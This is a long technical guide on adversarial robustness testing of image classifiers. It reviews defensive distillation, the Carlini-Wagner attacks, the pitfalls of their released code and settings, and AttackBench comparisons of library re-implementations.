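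The 100% says little by itself, because Carlini and Wagner counted any image with the target label as a success, however large the change. The useful evidence is the distance, given here as a mean over randomly chosen targets:

| Distance | Dataset | Ordinary | Distilled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
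| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| L-infinity | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added "almost no value". This describes MNIST better than CIFAR-10, where distillation raised two of the three distances by about 80%. The CIFAR-10 perturbations were still very small, so distillation fell far short of the near-immunity suggested by the original success rates.

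*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found a similar pattern with the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. The attack uses only the network's labels, so masked gradients cannot stop it. Distillation with Carlini and Wagner's released training code raised the median squared distance from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and from 0.0000056 to 0.000013 on CIFAR-10, which correspond to increases in L2 distance of about 8% and 52%.

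These comparisons do not show that distillation caused the increase on CIFAR-10, because chance variation in training could also explain it. Carlini and Wagner tested the effect more directly on MNIST by training networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The saliency-map attack's success fell quickly as the temperature rose, but the L2 attack's mean distance was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). They report no such test for CIFAR-10.

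Papernot and colleagues had also estimated the fewest pixels an attacker must change on MNIST, taking the easiest of the nine wrong labels for each image. Their estimate rose from 12 pixels to 108 at a temperature of 20. By the same measure, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed an average of 8.5 pixels on the ordinary network and 10 on the one distilled at a temperature of 100. The estimate of 108 is close to the 112-pixel limit at which the saliency-map attack stopped, so it probably reflects that limit more than the network.

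### Two opposite findings in July 2016

Papernot and colleagues presented defensive distillation at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy on 24 May 2016. In July, two short papers drew opposite conclusions about it, using the same dataset and the same nine-layer network design.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired the saliency-map attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the logits by the temperature, took the gradients of the resulting probabilities, and chose one pixel at a time with a simpler score. The repaired attack reached the chosen label on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average.

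In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), Papernot and McDaniel ran the fast gradient sign method with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and concluded that distillation stops this attack as well. They neither cited nor ran Carlini and Wagner's attack in the report, which is dated 19 July.

| Attack on MNIST | Success, ordinary network | Success, distilled at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, as first tested | 95.89% | 0.45% |
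| Fast gradient sign | 88.03% | under 1.5% |
| Saliency map, repaired | 86% | 96.4% |

These numbers can all be correct because they measure how particular attacks performed. The first two attacks performed badly on the distilled network for reasons that had little to do with how close its adversarial examples were to the original inputs. More attacks with the same weakness would have made the evidence for distillation look stronger without improving it.

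Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison in the last row isn't entirely fair, because they had changed the attack to work well on distilled networks. The row therefore may not show that distillation makes a network easier to fool. A difference between two networks measures the defence only if the attack comes about equally close to the true minimum on both.

The two short papers also used different threat models. Carlini and Wagner counted changed pixels, while Papernot and McDaniel allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3. An adversarial example with 36 heavily altered pixels doesn't refute a claim of robustness to changes of at most 0.3 per pixel.

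Carlini and Wagner supplied the missing evidence in a later, longer paper. Their L-infinity attack on the distilled MNIST network found adversarial examples at a mean distance of 0.14, counting only the easiest wrong label for each image. At least half of the images must therefore have an adversarial example within 0.3, because otherwise the mean would be above 0.15. The fast gradient sign method had found one for fewer than 1.5% of the images.

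Papernot and McDaniel, who designed the defence, accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that it had failed. They wrote that attackers "can now" evade it, and identified gradient masking as the reason that optimisation attacks succeeded where earlier attacks had failed.

### Transferring examples from an undefended network

Adversarial examples made on one network often fool another network trained for the same task, which researchers call transfer. An attacker facing masked gradients can therefore attack an ordinary network and try the resulting examples on the defended one. Carlini and Wagner made this a second test for defences.

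An image that barely changes the label on one network may not change it on another. Carlini and Wagner therefore raised the confidence parameter κ, which makes the target's logit lead by a wider margin on the first network. They began by testing transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training images. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40.

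A tester can't simply copy these values of κ, because the margin is measured in the first network's logits, whose scale depends on how that network was trained. A larger κ also needs a larger change to the image, and Carlini and Wagner don't report how far the images at κ = 40 are from the originals. The experiment shows that masked gradients do not protect the distilled network, but it doesn't give a robust accuracy at any stated budget. To get one, a tester would have to record the distance of every example that transfers.

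In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), a team that included Papernot and McDaniel ran a similar test with an attacker who had less access and saw only the labels that the defended network returned. The attacker used these labels to train a substitute network, then applied the fast gradient sign method to the substitute. The team tested networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The method failed when applied directly to these networks, but examples made on the substitute succeeded at every temperature. This undermines the July finding, because distillation had seemed to stop the same attack.

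Carlini and Wagner argue that any robust defence must prevent transfer, because otherwise an attacker could always create adversarial examples on an easier network and use them against the defended one. But a defence that prevents transfer is not necessarily robust. Examples can also fail to transfer because the two networks are too different, even when the defended network has its own adversarial examples close to the original inputs.

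### What Carlini and Wagner released and requested

Carlini and Wagner hoped that their attacks would become a benchmark for new defences. Carlini's release page, *Robust Neural Network Attacks*, offers the code under a BSD licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it as long as they keep the copyright notice. The package contains the three attacks, a script that trains the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, another that sets up the Inception network for ImageNet, and a test script. According to the paper, the release also includes everything needed to reproduce its tables and figures.

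Carlini kept the interface small. A tester writes a class that returns the model's logits and specifies the image size and the number of colour channels and labels. A single call then runs the attack on a batch of images. The short July paper had a separate release, with code for its networks and its repaired attack.

Carlini and Wagner made two requests of anyone proposing a defence:

- Attack the defended model directly with a powerful attack such as theirs, and make sure to establish robustness under L2 distance.
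- Make high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and show that they do not transfer to the defended one.

They single out L2 on the grounds that a defence that stops their L2 attack will also stop the other two. This is plausible for the L0 attack, which runs the L2 attack in every round. It is less obvious for the L-infinity attack, which minimises a different penalty, and they give no experiment to support it. A tester whose threat model uses L-infinity should run that attack too.

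The July paper had advised defenders to work out why an attack fails and to consider attacks aimed at their specific defence, which is harder to package as code. Distillation would have failed such an inspection quickly, because printing a few logits would have shown how large they were.

The later paper *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* used both Carlini and Wagner's network designs and their original attack code, which it ran at a stated version with default settings. The attack's median score, converted to ordinary L2 distance, was about 1.31 on MNIST and 0.15 on CIFAR-10, close to the means of 1.36 and 0.17 that Carlini and Wagner had published for the easiest target.

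DeepFool did not reproduce as well. The version in Foolbox, a library of attacks, had a median distance of about 0.13 on CIFAR-10, while Carlini and Wagner reported a mean of 0.85 for their own version. A few very large distances could explain part of this gap, because they raise a mean much more than a median. DeepFool beat the released attack on CIFAR-10 and on all three ImageNet networks in this comparison. A model that withstands the released attack at its default settings may therefore still fail against an older, simpler one.

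Papernot and McDaniel tested their 2017 revision of distillation with an optimisation attack that they credit to Carlini and Wagner. They call it AdaDelta, which is the name of a different optimiser from the Adam used in the 2016 paper. The revised network can place a suspicious image in an extra "outlier" class, and they counted that as a successful defence. They found a gap at values of κ between 2 and 2.5, where the attack still succeeded, which a test at κ = 0 alone could have missed. They also attacked the network through both defended and undefended substitute models, and took the similar results as a sign that the new version was less likely to mask gradients.

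Carlini and Wagner presented their attacks as a minimum check, not as proof of robustness. A defence that passes is in roughly the same position as defensive distillation in May 2016, when it had resisted a strong published attack but nobody had yet adapted one to it. Several later defences passed this check and were then broken by attacks designed for them.

Distillation makes gradients vanish only at the softmax, and the L2 attack avoids the problem by using the logits, which come just before it. A defence that acts earlier, such as the pixel rounding described in the first section, makes the gradients of the logits zero too. The released attack then fails even though adversarial examples still exist.

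## Running the released code: settings, cost and input scale

A badly configured attack can fail on a model that has no defence. Several mistakes with the released code produce no error message, so a model can look robust just because someone gave the program pixels on the wrong scale.

### What goes in and what comes out

Copies of the L2 code differ slightly. Unless another source is named, the details below come from a copy of *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016). Later researchers added one parameter to this copy, but the L2 attack doesn't use it.

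The tester first wraps the model in a class whose `predict` method returns logits. Carlini describes the image size as a single number, such as 28 for MNIST, so the images must be square. The attack then takes an array of images and an array of labels, which has one row per image with a 1 for one label and a 0 for every other. For an attack that tries to turn a handwritten 7 into a 1, the row is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

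By default the attack is targeted, and the second array holds the labels the attacker wants. In an untargeted attack, the array holds the correct labels. If a tester passes the correct labels but leaves the attack targeted, the program searches for an image that the model classifies correctly and immediately finds one at almost zero distance. The tiny distances can then be misread as extreme fragility, and the correct labels as full robustness.

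Carlini (2016) gives a complete example in *test_attack.py*. The script pairs the first MNIST test image with each of the nine wrong labels and attacks all nine pairs in one batch. The number of images has to be a multiple of the batch size because the program fixes the size of its arrays in advance. The script prints the model's scores and the L2 distance for each result, but it doesn't check whether the attack reached its target or whether the model classified the original correctly.

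Testers need to check for themselves whether the L2 attack succeeded, because it returns an array of zeros when it finds nothing. On the scale this code uses, that array is a uniform mid-grey image, at a distance of 14 from a digit drawn in pure black and white. Including one such failure among 100 MNIST images would raise a mean distance from 1.76 to 1.88. Checking the label can miss a failure, because the model may happen to give the grey image the target label.

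If the L0 attack fails in its first round, the released code returns nothing and the program stops with an error. *Adversarial Survey*, the code for Su, Zhang and colleagues' (2018) comparison of 18 ImageNet models, avoids this error by filling failed results with "not a number" values.

Carlini's L0 code also raises an error if the model's scores all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, because such scores are likely to be probabilities. The copy of the L2 file has no such check, so printing a few scores before a long run is worthwhile.

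### The default settings

| Setting | Default | What changing it does |
|---|---|---|
| Search steps | 9 | More steps bring c closer to the smallest value that works |
| Iterations per step | 10,000 | More iterations bring each search closer to its minimum |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | A smaller rate finds closer images but needs more iterations |
| Initial c | 0.001 | A good first guess saves search steps |
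| Confidence κ | 0 | A higher value gives a wider margin and a larger perturbation |
| Early stopping | Differs between copies | Saves time but can end a slow search too soon |
| Batch size | 1 | Larger batches make better use of a graphics processor |
| Pixel range | −0.5 to 0.5 | Must match the images |

Carlini writes that each setting makes the attack stronger in one direction and faster in the other. This is a good guide for the search steps and the iterations, but the effect of the learning rate depends on the number of iterations. With the tanh conversion, a black pixel starts at w = −7.6 and reaches a tenth of full brightness at about w = −1.1. Adam typically moves each variable by roughly the learning rate per iteration, so this change takes around 650 iterations at a rate of 0.01 and 6,500 at 0.001. A tester who lowers the rate for better results and also cuts the iterations to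 1,000 may leave the black background of an MNIST digit almost untouched.

Early stopping is off in this copy of the L2 file. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner*, turns early stopping on but keeps the other main defaults (10,000 iterations, a learning rate of 0.01 and an initial c of 0.001). Early stopping compares the loss with its earlier value after every tenth of the iterations and ends the current binary search step if the loss hasn't fallen by at least 0.01%. The released code adds up the loss over the whole batch, so the step can end while one image is still improving slowly because the others have stalled.

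A bug also affects the images that are hardest to attack. At the first iteration, the program has no earlier loss to compare with, so it uses 1,000,000. If the loss is higher than that, the step ends before the search begins. For a single image whose correct class leads the target by more than 10, this happens once c reaches 100,000. Ecosyste.ms' *carlini/nn_robust_attacks issues and pull requests* lists a closed pull request titled "Modified prev init value to avoid early breaking", which evidently concerns this line. Anyone who uses early stopping should check that their copy starts from infinity instead.

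### What the paper describes and the code leaves out

Carlini and Wagner used 20 search steps to compare objective functions, but the code's default is nine. A tester can run 20 by changing one setting. With ten or more steps, the code uses the last one to repeat the search at the smallest c that has worked so far.

The released code doesn't include the random starting points that Carlini and Wagner describe. Every search step begins at the original image, so running the attack twice mostly repeats the same search. To add random starts, a tester has to edit the line that sets the initial change to zero. Adding noise to the input images instead would be a mistake, because the program would measure distances from the noisy images.

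The code also returns continuous values, leaving out the rounding to 256 pixel values and the greedy search that repairs any attack the rounding breaks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between −½ and ½ of a step of 1/255, together they move the image by an L2 distance of about 0.06. The attack's average perturbation towards the easiest label was only 0.17, so rounding can easily push an image back across the boundary. One user in the issue list asked why saving the images had damaged the perturbations.

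The simplest remedy is to round every result, run it through the model again and count only those that still work. A small positive κ helps more results survive rounding. In the linear example, where the gradient of the lead is (3, 4), rounding moves each pixel by at most 0.5/255, so it changes the lead by at most (3 + 4) × 0.5/255, or 0.014. Setting κ to 0.014 therefore protects every result from rounding and adds only 0.003 to the distance.

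When the code from Su, Zhang and colleagues exports a picture file, it cuts off the fractional part of each pixel value instead of rounding, which makes pixels slightly darker on average. It also saves the exact values in a separate file, and any later measurement should use those.

### Following the search for c

In the same linear example, the attack works once c reaches 0.16. The program has nine steps to search for that value. It multiplies c by ten until the attack succeeds, then at each remaining step tries the midpoint between the largest c that has failed and the smallest that has worked.

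| Step | c | Where the search settles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | Fails |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.025 | Fails |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | Fails |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | Works |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.4 | Works |
| 6 | 0.325 | 0.4 | Works |
| 7 | 0.2125 | 0.4 | Works |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.39 | Fails |
| 9 | 0.184 | 0.4 | Works |

The table assumes that gradient descent settles exactly at the minimum. The program counts a step as a success if the image has the target label at any iteration, so a slight overshoot would make step 8 a success, because its minimum is just short of the boundary. The program returns the closest successful image from all nine steps.

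With only three search steps, the program would stop at c = 0.1 and report that the attack failed, although an adversarial example exists at 0.4. Starting too low has the same effect, since five steps from 0.00001 also end at 0.1.

The default search starts at a c of 0.001 and can reach 100,000 in nine steps, which is an ample range. Five steps can reach only 10. In the linear setting, the smallest c that works is proportional to the distance at which the label changes, so a more robust model tends to need a higher c. Cutting the steps can therefore make the more robust models look more robust than they are, which distorts a comparison between defences.

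Steps 5 to 9 don't improve the result in the linear example, because every success ends at the same distance. In a real network they usually shorten the perturbation. Testers need these steps if they report distances, but not if they only check whether any adversarial example exists.

### What a run costs

Nine binary search steps of 10,000 iterations each make 90,000 iterations per batch, and each iteration takes a forward and a backward pass through the model. The most thorough projected gradient descent run in the first section, with 100 steps from each of 20 starts, takes 2,000 iterations.

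If a batch holds 100 images and each iteration takes 0.01 seconds, an untargeted attack on 1,000 images takes up to 2.5 hours. Targeting all nine wrong labels for each image takes up to 22.5 hours.

Carlini and Wagner give no exact running times, because they had optimised some attacks more than others and thought a comparison would be unfair. They report that their L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks. They made it 10 to 100 times faster by running hundreds of attacks at once on a graphics processor, but didn't do the same for the L0 and L-infinity attacks. The released L0 code still handles one image at a time.

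Most users reduce the settings to save time. Carlini did too, in a sample script that uses 1,000 iterations instead of 10,000. Two ports (re-implementations in other libraries) make larger cuts: Baidu's (2019) for its Perceptron robustness benchmark, and MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*. Both also start from a c of 0.01 and use a learning rate of 0.005.

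| Settings | Search steps | Iterations per step | Most iterations per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's comparison of objectives | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Carlini's L2 defaults | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Carlini's sample script | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Su, Zhang and colleagues' example command | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Baidu's and MindSpore's defaults | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Cutting the iterations to 1,000 is reasonable on an ordinary network, where Adam has usually come close to the optimum by then. That number is less certain to be enough for a defended network, which may be harder to search. The example command from Su, Zhang and colleagues also lowers the learning rate to 0.001, and combining few iterations with a low learning rate can leave black pixels almost unchanged. This probably does less harm on their ImageNet photographs than it would on MNIST, because photographs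 contain fewer purely black pixels.

A tester can save time without weakening a robust accuracy figure by running a fast version of the attack on every image, then running the full settings only on the images for which the fast run found no adversarial example within the distance budget. The fast run's successes are just as valid. This doesn't work for a mean or median distance, because a longer search might have found closer examples for the images where the fast run succeeded.

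### Pixel scale and preprocessing

Moving pixels from a range of 0 to 1 to one of −0.5 to 0.5 doesn't change any distance, because the width of the range is still 1. Other ranges do change it. On a range k times as wide, the perturbation is k times as long. The attack minimises the squared distance plus c times f, and f doesn't depend on how the pixels are written down, so c has to grow by k² to keep the same balance. For the linear example, this gives:

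| Pixel range | Distance | Smallest c that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, or −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0 to 255 | 102 | 10,404 |

On the 0-to-255 range, a search with the default settings fails at c = 10,000 on the eighth step. It succeeds at c = 100,000 on the ninth, which leaves no steps to refine the result. A five-step search starting from 0.01 would stop at c = 100 without finding an adversarial example, so the image would appear robust. Baidu's port avoids the problem by dividing the squared distance by the square of the range, so the same c works on every scale. The learning rate needs no adjustment in either case, because it applies to w, whose scale doesn't depend on the pixel range.

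The released code makes no such correction, and giving it pixels from 0 to 1 has a worse effect. The program doubles each pixel value and applies the inverse of tanh, which exists only for numbers between −1 and 1. Any pixel brighter than 0.5 becomes "not a number", and so do the distance and the model's scores for that image. Every comparison with such a value is false, so the program never records a success. It runs all its iterations and returns the grey image. On MNIST, where every digit has bright strokes, the attack would fail on every image and the model would appear perfectly robust.

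The tester therefore has to subtract 0.5 from each pixel before the attack and, if the model expects values from 0 to 1, add it back inside `predict`. One closed pull request proposed making the range configurable. A later issue, titled "no boxmin and boxmax in L_0 and L_inf", suggests that the range can be set in newer copies of the L2 file but not in the L0 and L_inf attacks.

Many models also expect normalised images, in which each colour channel has had its mean subtracted and been divided by its standard deviation. If the tester normalises the images before the attack, the attack measures distances in normalised units. With a standard deviation of 0.25 for every channel, a distance of 0.4 before normalisation becomes 1.6, and the model looks four times as robust. If the channels have different standard deviations, no single factor converts the distances back. The attack's pixel limits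 are also wrong, because black and white no longer lie at −0.5 and 0.5.

The solution is to do the normalisation inside `predict`:

predict(x) = model((x + 0.5 − mean) / standard deviation)

When normalisation is inside `predict`, the attack searches over ordinary pixels and the gradient passes through the normalisation automatically. Cropping and resizing belong inside `predict` for the same reason, if the threat model is about changes to the original picture.

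Image size affects L2 distance even when the pixel range is right. The models that Su, Zhang and colleagues tested include some that take images 224 pixels wide and one that takes images 331 pixels wide. The same average change per pixel gives an L2 distance 1.48 times as large on the bigger image. A report of an L2 distance should therefore include the image size as well as the pixel range.

### Running the code in 2026

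Carlini wrote the attacks for the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. In that version, a programmer first describes a calculation, using placeholders for the data, and then runs it in a session. The second version replaced sessions with ordinary function calls, according to TensorFlow's migration guide. The released code therefore doesn't run unchanged on a current installation. It stops with errors about missing `placeholder` and `Session` attributes, like those dbiber reported in the programming forum post *Missing attributes in tensorflow 2.x+*.

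Carlini's installation steps don't specify versions, so following them today doesn't recreate the original set-up. Users have opened issues asking which versions of TensorFlow and Keras they need. Su, Zhang and colleagues tested their modified copy of the L2 attack with Python 3.6.5 and TensorFlow 1.8, a sensible combination to try in an isolated environment. TensorFlow 2 also provides the old calls through its compatibility module, `tf.compat.v1`, which may be enough for the attack files, but the scripts that build and train the example networks may need further changes.

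The published examples also contain small errors. The guide's example imports the attack from a file called `robust_attacks`, while the sample script imports it from `l2_attack`. The sample script's ImageNet option uses Python's `random` module without importing it, so that option fails with an error.

An old environment is most useful for reproducing the 2016 results or checking another implementation against the original. It doesn't help much with a PyTorch model, because the model has to be part of the attack's TensorFlow calculation. Testers with PyTorch models normally use a port of the attack, such as the L2 version in Foolbox or Villalba's PyTorch version.

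## Choosing among re-implementations of the same attack

A faithful port of the Carlini-Wagner attack would find adversarial examples at about the same distances as the released code. But ports differ in how they set c, when they stop and even how they compute the loss, and these differences can make the same model look fragile or robust.

Papernot and colleagues argue that robustness results from different attack implementations aren't comparable, because a high score may only reflect a weak implementation. They intended CleverHans, their library of attacks, to supply shared reference implementations. Writing an attack from a published formula doesn't remove the risk of a faulty implementation. Their report omits the sign function from its formula for the fast gradient sign method, so a programmer who copied the formula would build a different attack.

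### Version numbers that track results

CleverHans numbers its releases in three parts, such as 2.1.0. In most software, the first number changes only when an update breaks programs written for the old version, and a bug fix changes only the last. Papernot and colleagues also treat benchmark results as something users rely on, so if fixing a bug in an attack lowers a model's measured accuracy from 65% to 61%, the next release after 2.1.0 has to be 3.0.0, even if every user's program still runs.

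Under this rule, results from versions 2.1.0 and 2.4.0 are comparable, but results from versions 2 and 3 may not be. The release notes state whether a new major version invalidates earlier results. The report recommends using the latest release for new results, and the original version for comparisons with a published figure. The library doesn't supply test data or preprocessing, so authors have to describe those separately.

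Using the old version keeps the comparison consistent but also keeps the old bugs. If a bug affects one defence more than another, two papers can use the same version and still rank the defences wrongly. It is safer to run both versions, the old one to reproduce the published figure and the new one to get a better estimate.

The rule also covers only bugs that someone has found and fixed. The report claims that high accuracy measured with CleverHans assures researchers that their model is robust. This goes too far, because a shared implementation makes results consistent without making the attack strong.

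### The libraries and their default settings

Four other libraries matter most for the comparisons below. Foolbox works with PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) supports PyTorch, TensorFlow and several other frameworks. Torchattacks supports only PyTorch. Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed wrote Adversarial Library, often abbreviated to AdvLib in later comparisons.

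ART has the L0, L2 and L-infinity versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, while Foolbox and Torchattacks have only L2. The default settings also differ widely. The table compares the L2 ports with Carlini's code and adds ARES, another robustness library.

| Code | Search steps | Iterations per step | Learning rate | Initial c | Most iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
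| Foolbox | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 800 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Torchattacks | None | 50 | 0.01 | 1 (fixed) | 50 |

If a paper gives only "we used the C&W attack with default settings," the attack could therefore have run for anywhere from 50 to 90,000 iterations. ARES partly makes up for its short runs with a learning rate 20 times as high, which makes it somewhat less precise. ART's port also differs by searching for a good step size at each iteration (a line search), according to its documentation.

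With its default settings, Torchattacks' attack fails even on the two-pixel example from the earlier sections, where an adversarial example exists at a distance of 0.4. Adam changes each w by about 0.01 per iteration, so 50 iterations can lower it from 0 to about −0.5. That darkens each mid-grey pixel by 0.23 and reduces the correct class's lead by (3 + 4) × 0.23, or about 1.6, which is less than the initial lead of 2.

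Defaults can also change between releases. Torchattacks' documentation warns that the default c rarely produces adversarial images and suggests a higher value "like 1", but the default is already 1. The warning probably dates from a version with a lower default, so two papers that used Torchattacks' defaults may have run different attacks.

A tester working in 2026 should also check when the library last had a release and whether anyone answers its bug reports, because a library that installs without errors may have had no fixes for years.

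### How AttackBench compares implementations

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under equal conditions. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the code of the attacks' inventors. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models, using the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet photographs. (The paper also reports a total of 815 experiments, but its own breakdown adds up to 650.)

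AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. It wraps the model in a program that counts the passes. When an attack has used them all, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code keeps running but makes no more progress. The wrapper also records the closest adversarial example that the attack found.

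Fixed-budget attacks don't search for the smallest perturbation, so AttackBench runs them at up to ten budgets per image. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one of each, then does a binary search between those two budgets. All attacks are untargeted and use their default settings, except that AttackBench adjusted the search steps and iterations of the Carlini-Wagner ports to fit 2,000 passes.

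#### The optimality score

AttackBench scores an attack by how close its distances come to the shortest ones that any of the attacks found. For each attack, it plots the model's robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. It does the same for an imaginary best attack, which uses the shortest distance found for each image. The score for one model is

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

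Here ρ is the model's accuracy on clean images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack leaves no image correctly classified. A is the area under the tested attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the best attack. The printed formula has ρ(ε₀), which would normally mean robust accuracy at ε₀, but in the paper's text ρ is the clean accuracy. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best distance on every image, and 0 if it finds no adversarial example within ε₀ for any image the model classified correctly.

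If the model classifies every clean image correctly, the area under a curve equals the average distance, with every failure and every distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. Suppose the shortest known distances for five images are 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40. Then ε₀ is 0.40, A* is 0.216 and the denominator is 0.184.

| Attack | Distances found | Area | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all attacks | 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.40 | 0.216 | 100% |
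| Port A | 0.06, 0.14, 0.25, 0.36, 0.50 | 0.242 | 86% |
| Port B | 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, none, none | 0.234 | 90% |

Port B fails on two of the five images but scores higher than port A, which never fails. The hardest images add little to the score because their shortest distances are already close to ε₀. A comparison therefore needs both optimality and the attack's success rate. AttackBench reports this rate with no limit on distance, and its successes include images that the model misclassified before the attack.

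The score also depends on which other attacks are in the comparison. If someone added an attack that reduced the third distance from 0.20 to 0.10, port A's score would fall from 86% to 77%, although its code and results hadn't changed.

### Five ports of the L2 attack

Cinà and colleagues tested five ports of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. The table shows their results on three of the CIFAR-10 models, as success rate / optimality in percent. C1 has no defence. C4 uses k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and disrupts the gradients. C5 combines adversarial training with data augmentation.

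| Port | C1, undefended | C4, disrupted gradients | C5, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 100 / 95.5 | 59.8 / 61.2 | 99.2 / 95.5 |
| Foolbox | 100 / 95.8 | 99.3 / 67.3 | 100 / 94.4 |
| Adversarial Library | 100 / 96.0 | 94.8 / 79.0 | 99.9 / 94.4 |
| Torchattacks | 100 / 65.3 | 51.4 / 69.3 | 72.9 / 84.4 |
| ART | 99.5 / 84.8 | 36.9 / 58.0 | 61.2 / 68.8 |
| Best attack of any kind | 100 / 98.9 | 100 / 95.8 | 100 / 98.4 |

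On C5, the best and worst ports differ by 27 points of optimality, while the best attack of any kind leads the best port by only 3. The choice of port therefore mattered much more than the choice between this attack and a newer one. With 10,000 test images, random variation in which images were selected would typically change a success rate by half a percentage point or less.

For C5, ART's port found no adversarial example at any distance for 38.8% of the images. A tester who relied on this run would therefore report a robust accuracy of at least 38.8% at every L2 budget, even one large enough to turn every image the same flat grey. With the CleverHans port, the minimum would be 0.8%.

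The port can also change how two defences compare. ART's port leaves 63.1% of images unbroken on C4 and 38.8% on C5, which makes C4, the model with disrupted gradients, look much stronger. Foolbox's port leaves 0.7% and 0%, so almost all of the difference disappears. The CleverHans port does very well on C5 but leaves 40.2% of images unbroken on C4, which contradicts the assurance in the CleverHans report.

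#### A problem with the scores of failing attacks

Some of the published optimality scores don't fit the formula. On C5, Torchattacks' version of Auto-PGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. Its 7.6% success rate probably comes from images that C5 already misclassified. An attack that does nothing should have an optimality score of 0, but the results table lists this one at 70.9%, higher than ART's Carlini-Wagner port.

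Optimality scores are therefore unreliable for implementations that often fail, and some are probably far too high. On C4, at least one attack had a success rate of only 34.5%, so the model's error rate on clean images is at most 34.5%. If the error rate is close to that limit, ART's port broke only about another 2.4% of images, too few to make its score of 58% plausible.

The adversarially trained model C3 does not have this problem, because all five ports succeeded on at least 99.4% of images. Their optimality ranged from 44.8% for Torchattacks to 95.2% for CleverHans, while the best attack scored 98.0%. C3 therefore gives stronger evidence than C5 that ports differ more than good attacks do.

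No port was best on every model. Only Foolbox's succeeded on more than 99% of images for all five CIFAR-10 models, which makes it the safest single choice for finding any adversarial example. But it scored only 77.0% on C3, so the distances it finds can be much too large.

### Where the differences come from

The code explains many of these results, although nobody has changed one feature at a time to measure its effect.

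#### A fixed c

Torchattacks' port doesn't search for c because, according to its documentation, the search would take too long. A fixed c of 1 is enough in the linear example, where any value from 0.16 up works. But a more robust model, with a distance d of 1 and a gradient length g of 1, needs a c of at least 2 by the earlier formula, 2d/g. With c fixed at 1, the attack covers only half that distance.

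This fits the port's results on C1 and C5. The port always succeeded on the undefended model but found long perturbations, which is expected when c is too large. It failed on 27.1% of images on the adversarially trained model, which is expected when c is too small. No single value of c would suit both models, so fixing c can distort the comparison between a defended model and its undefended baseline.

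#### Early stopping

Torchattacks checks the total loss for the batch each time it completes another 10% of the iterations. If the loss has risen since the previous check, the attack ends for every image, including any that are still improving. The loss can rise briefly just because the search has stepped back across the point where the label changes.

On C1, the port used an average of 201 forward passes out of a possible 1,000, as it would if it checked every 100 iterations and stopped at iteration 200. On C3, where its optimality was lowest, it used an average of 230. The CleverHans port used all 1,000 on both models and scored much higher.

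Stopping early doesn't always lower an attack's success rate, though. On C4, Foolbox's port used 301 forward passes and succeeded on 99.3% of images, while the CleverHans port used 1,000 and succeeded on 59.8%. A longer search may not help if it uses an unsuitable c or follows poor gradients.

The same option can also mean different things in different implementations. Foolbox's documentation describes its early-abort setting as stopping the inner search when it finds an adversarial example, whereas Carlini's code stops when the loss no longer improves. If Foolbox's code followed its description, it would stop before the distance term could shrink the perturbation. A tester should therefore check the code instead of relying on the setting's name.

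#### Extra backward passes

The Carlini-Wagner loss is a difference between two logits, and a program can compute its gradient with one backward pass. Cinà and colleagues found code that computes the two logits' gradients separately and then subtracts them. The result is the same, but each step needs two backward passes. Each step also needs one forward pass, so 2,000 passes allow 666 steps instead of 1,000.

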